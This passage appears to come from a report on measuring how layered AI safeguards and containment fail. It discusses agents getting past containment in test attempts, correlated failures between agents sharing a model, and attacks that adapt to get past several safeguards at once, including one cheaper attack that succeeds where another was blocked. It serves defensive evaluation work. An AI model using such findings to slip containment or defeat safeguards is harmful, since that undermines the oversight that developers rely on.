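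These tests need many attempts. About 59 out of 1,000 attempts will get past containment. Even if staff stop the agent all 59 times, their true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. If containment failed only once in 10,000 attempts, the developer would need about 590,000 attempts to observe 59 containment failures.

If the developer already suspects a particular cause, creating it on purpose takes less work than studying natural failures. For example, they could delete entries from the log, test each safeguard with and without the gaps, and weight the results by how often such gaps occur in practice. These tests will not find causes that nobody suspects, so the developer still needs to study some natural failures.

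Automated safeguards are easier to test together, because a developer can run them all on the same inputs and count the joint failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. If two agents failed independently, each on 39% of tasks (a rate from another of the paper's examples), the figure would be about 24%.

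When one agent hands work to another, poor work by the first could itself make the second fail. But their failures were less strongly linked when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model probably explains part of the link. Using a model from another company made no significant further difference. This doesn't fit well with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same company make more similar mistakes, although that study used multiple-choice questions.

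With attackers, the developer also has to choose which attacks to test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes three measurements for safeguards around a language model:

- whether attacks designed separately for each safeguard succeed on the same harmful requests
- whether the safeguards fail on exactly the same inputs
- how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards working together

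The second measurement gives the joint failure rate for a fixed set of inputs. Neither of the first two measurements predicts the third, because an attacker who faces all the safeguards can adapt to them.

Attacks may also succeed more easily on some requests, whatever the safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model as a baseline. Among seven safeguards, no pair had failures clearly more closely associated than the results of those two runs. A developer who finds that two safeguards often fail together therefore needs a similar baseline before concluding that the safeguards share a weakness.

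The failure rate can also change with the attack. One safeguard in the experiment reduced an attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the budget, succeeded 19% of the time. A safety case that used only the 3% figure would depend on attackers choosing the first method.
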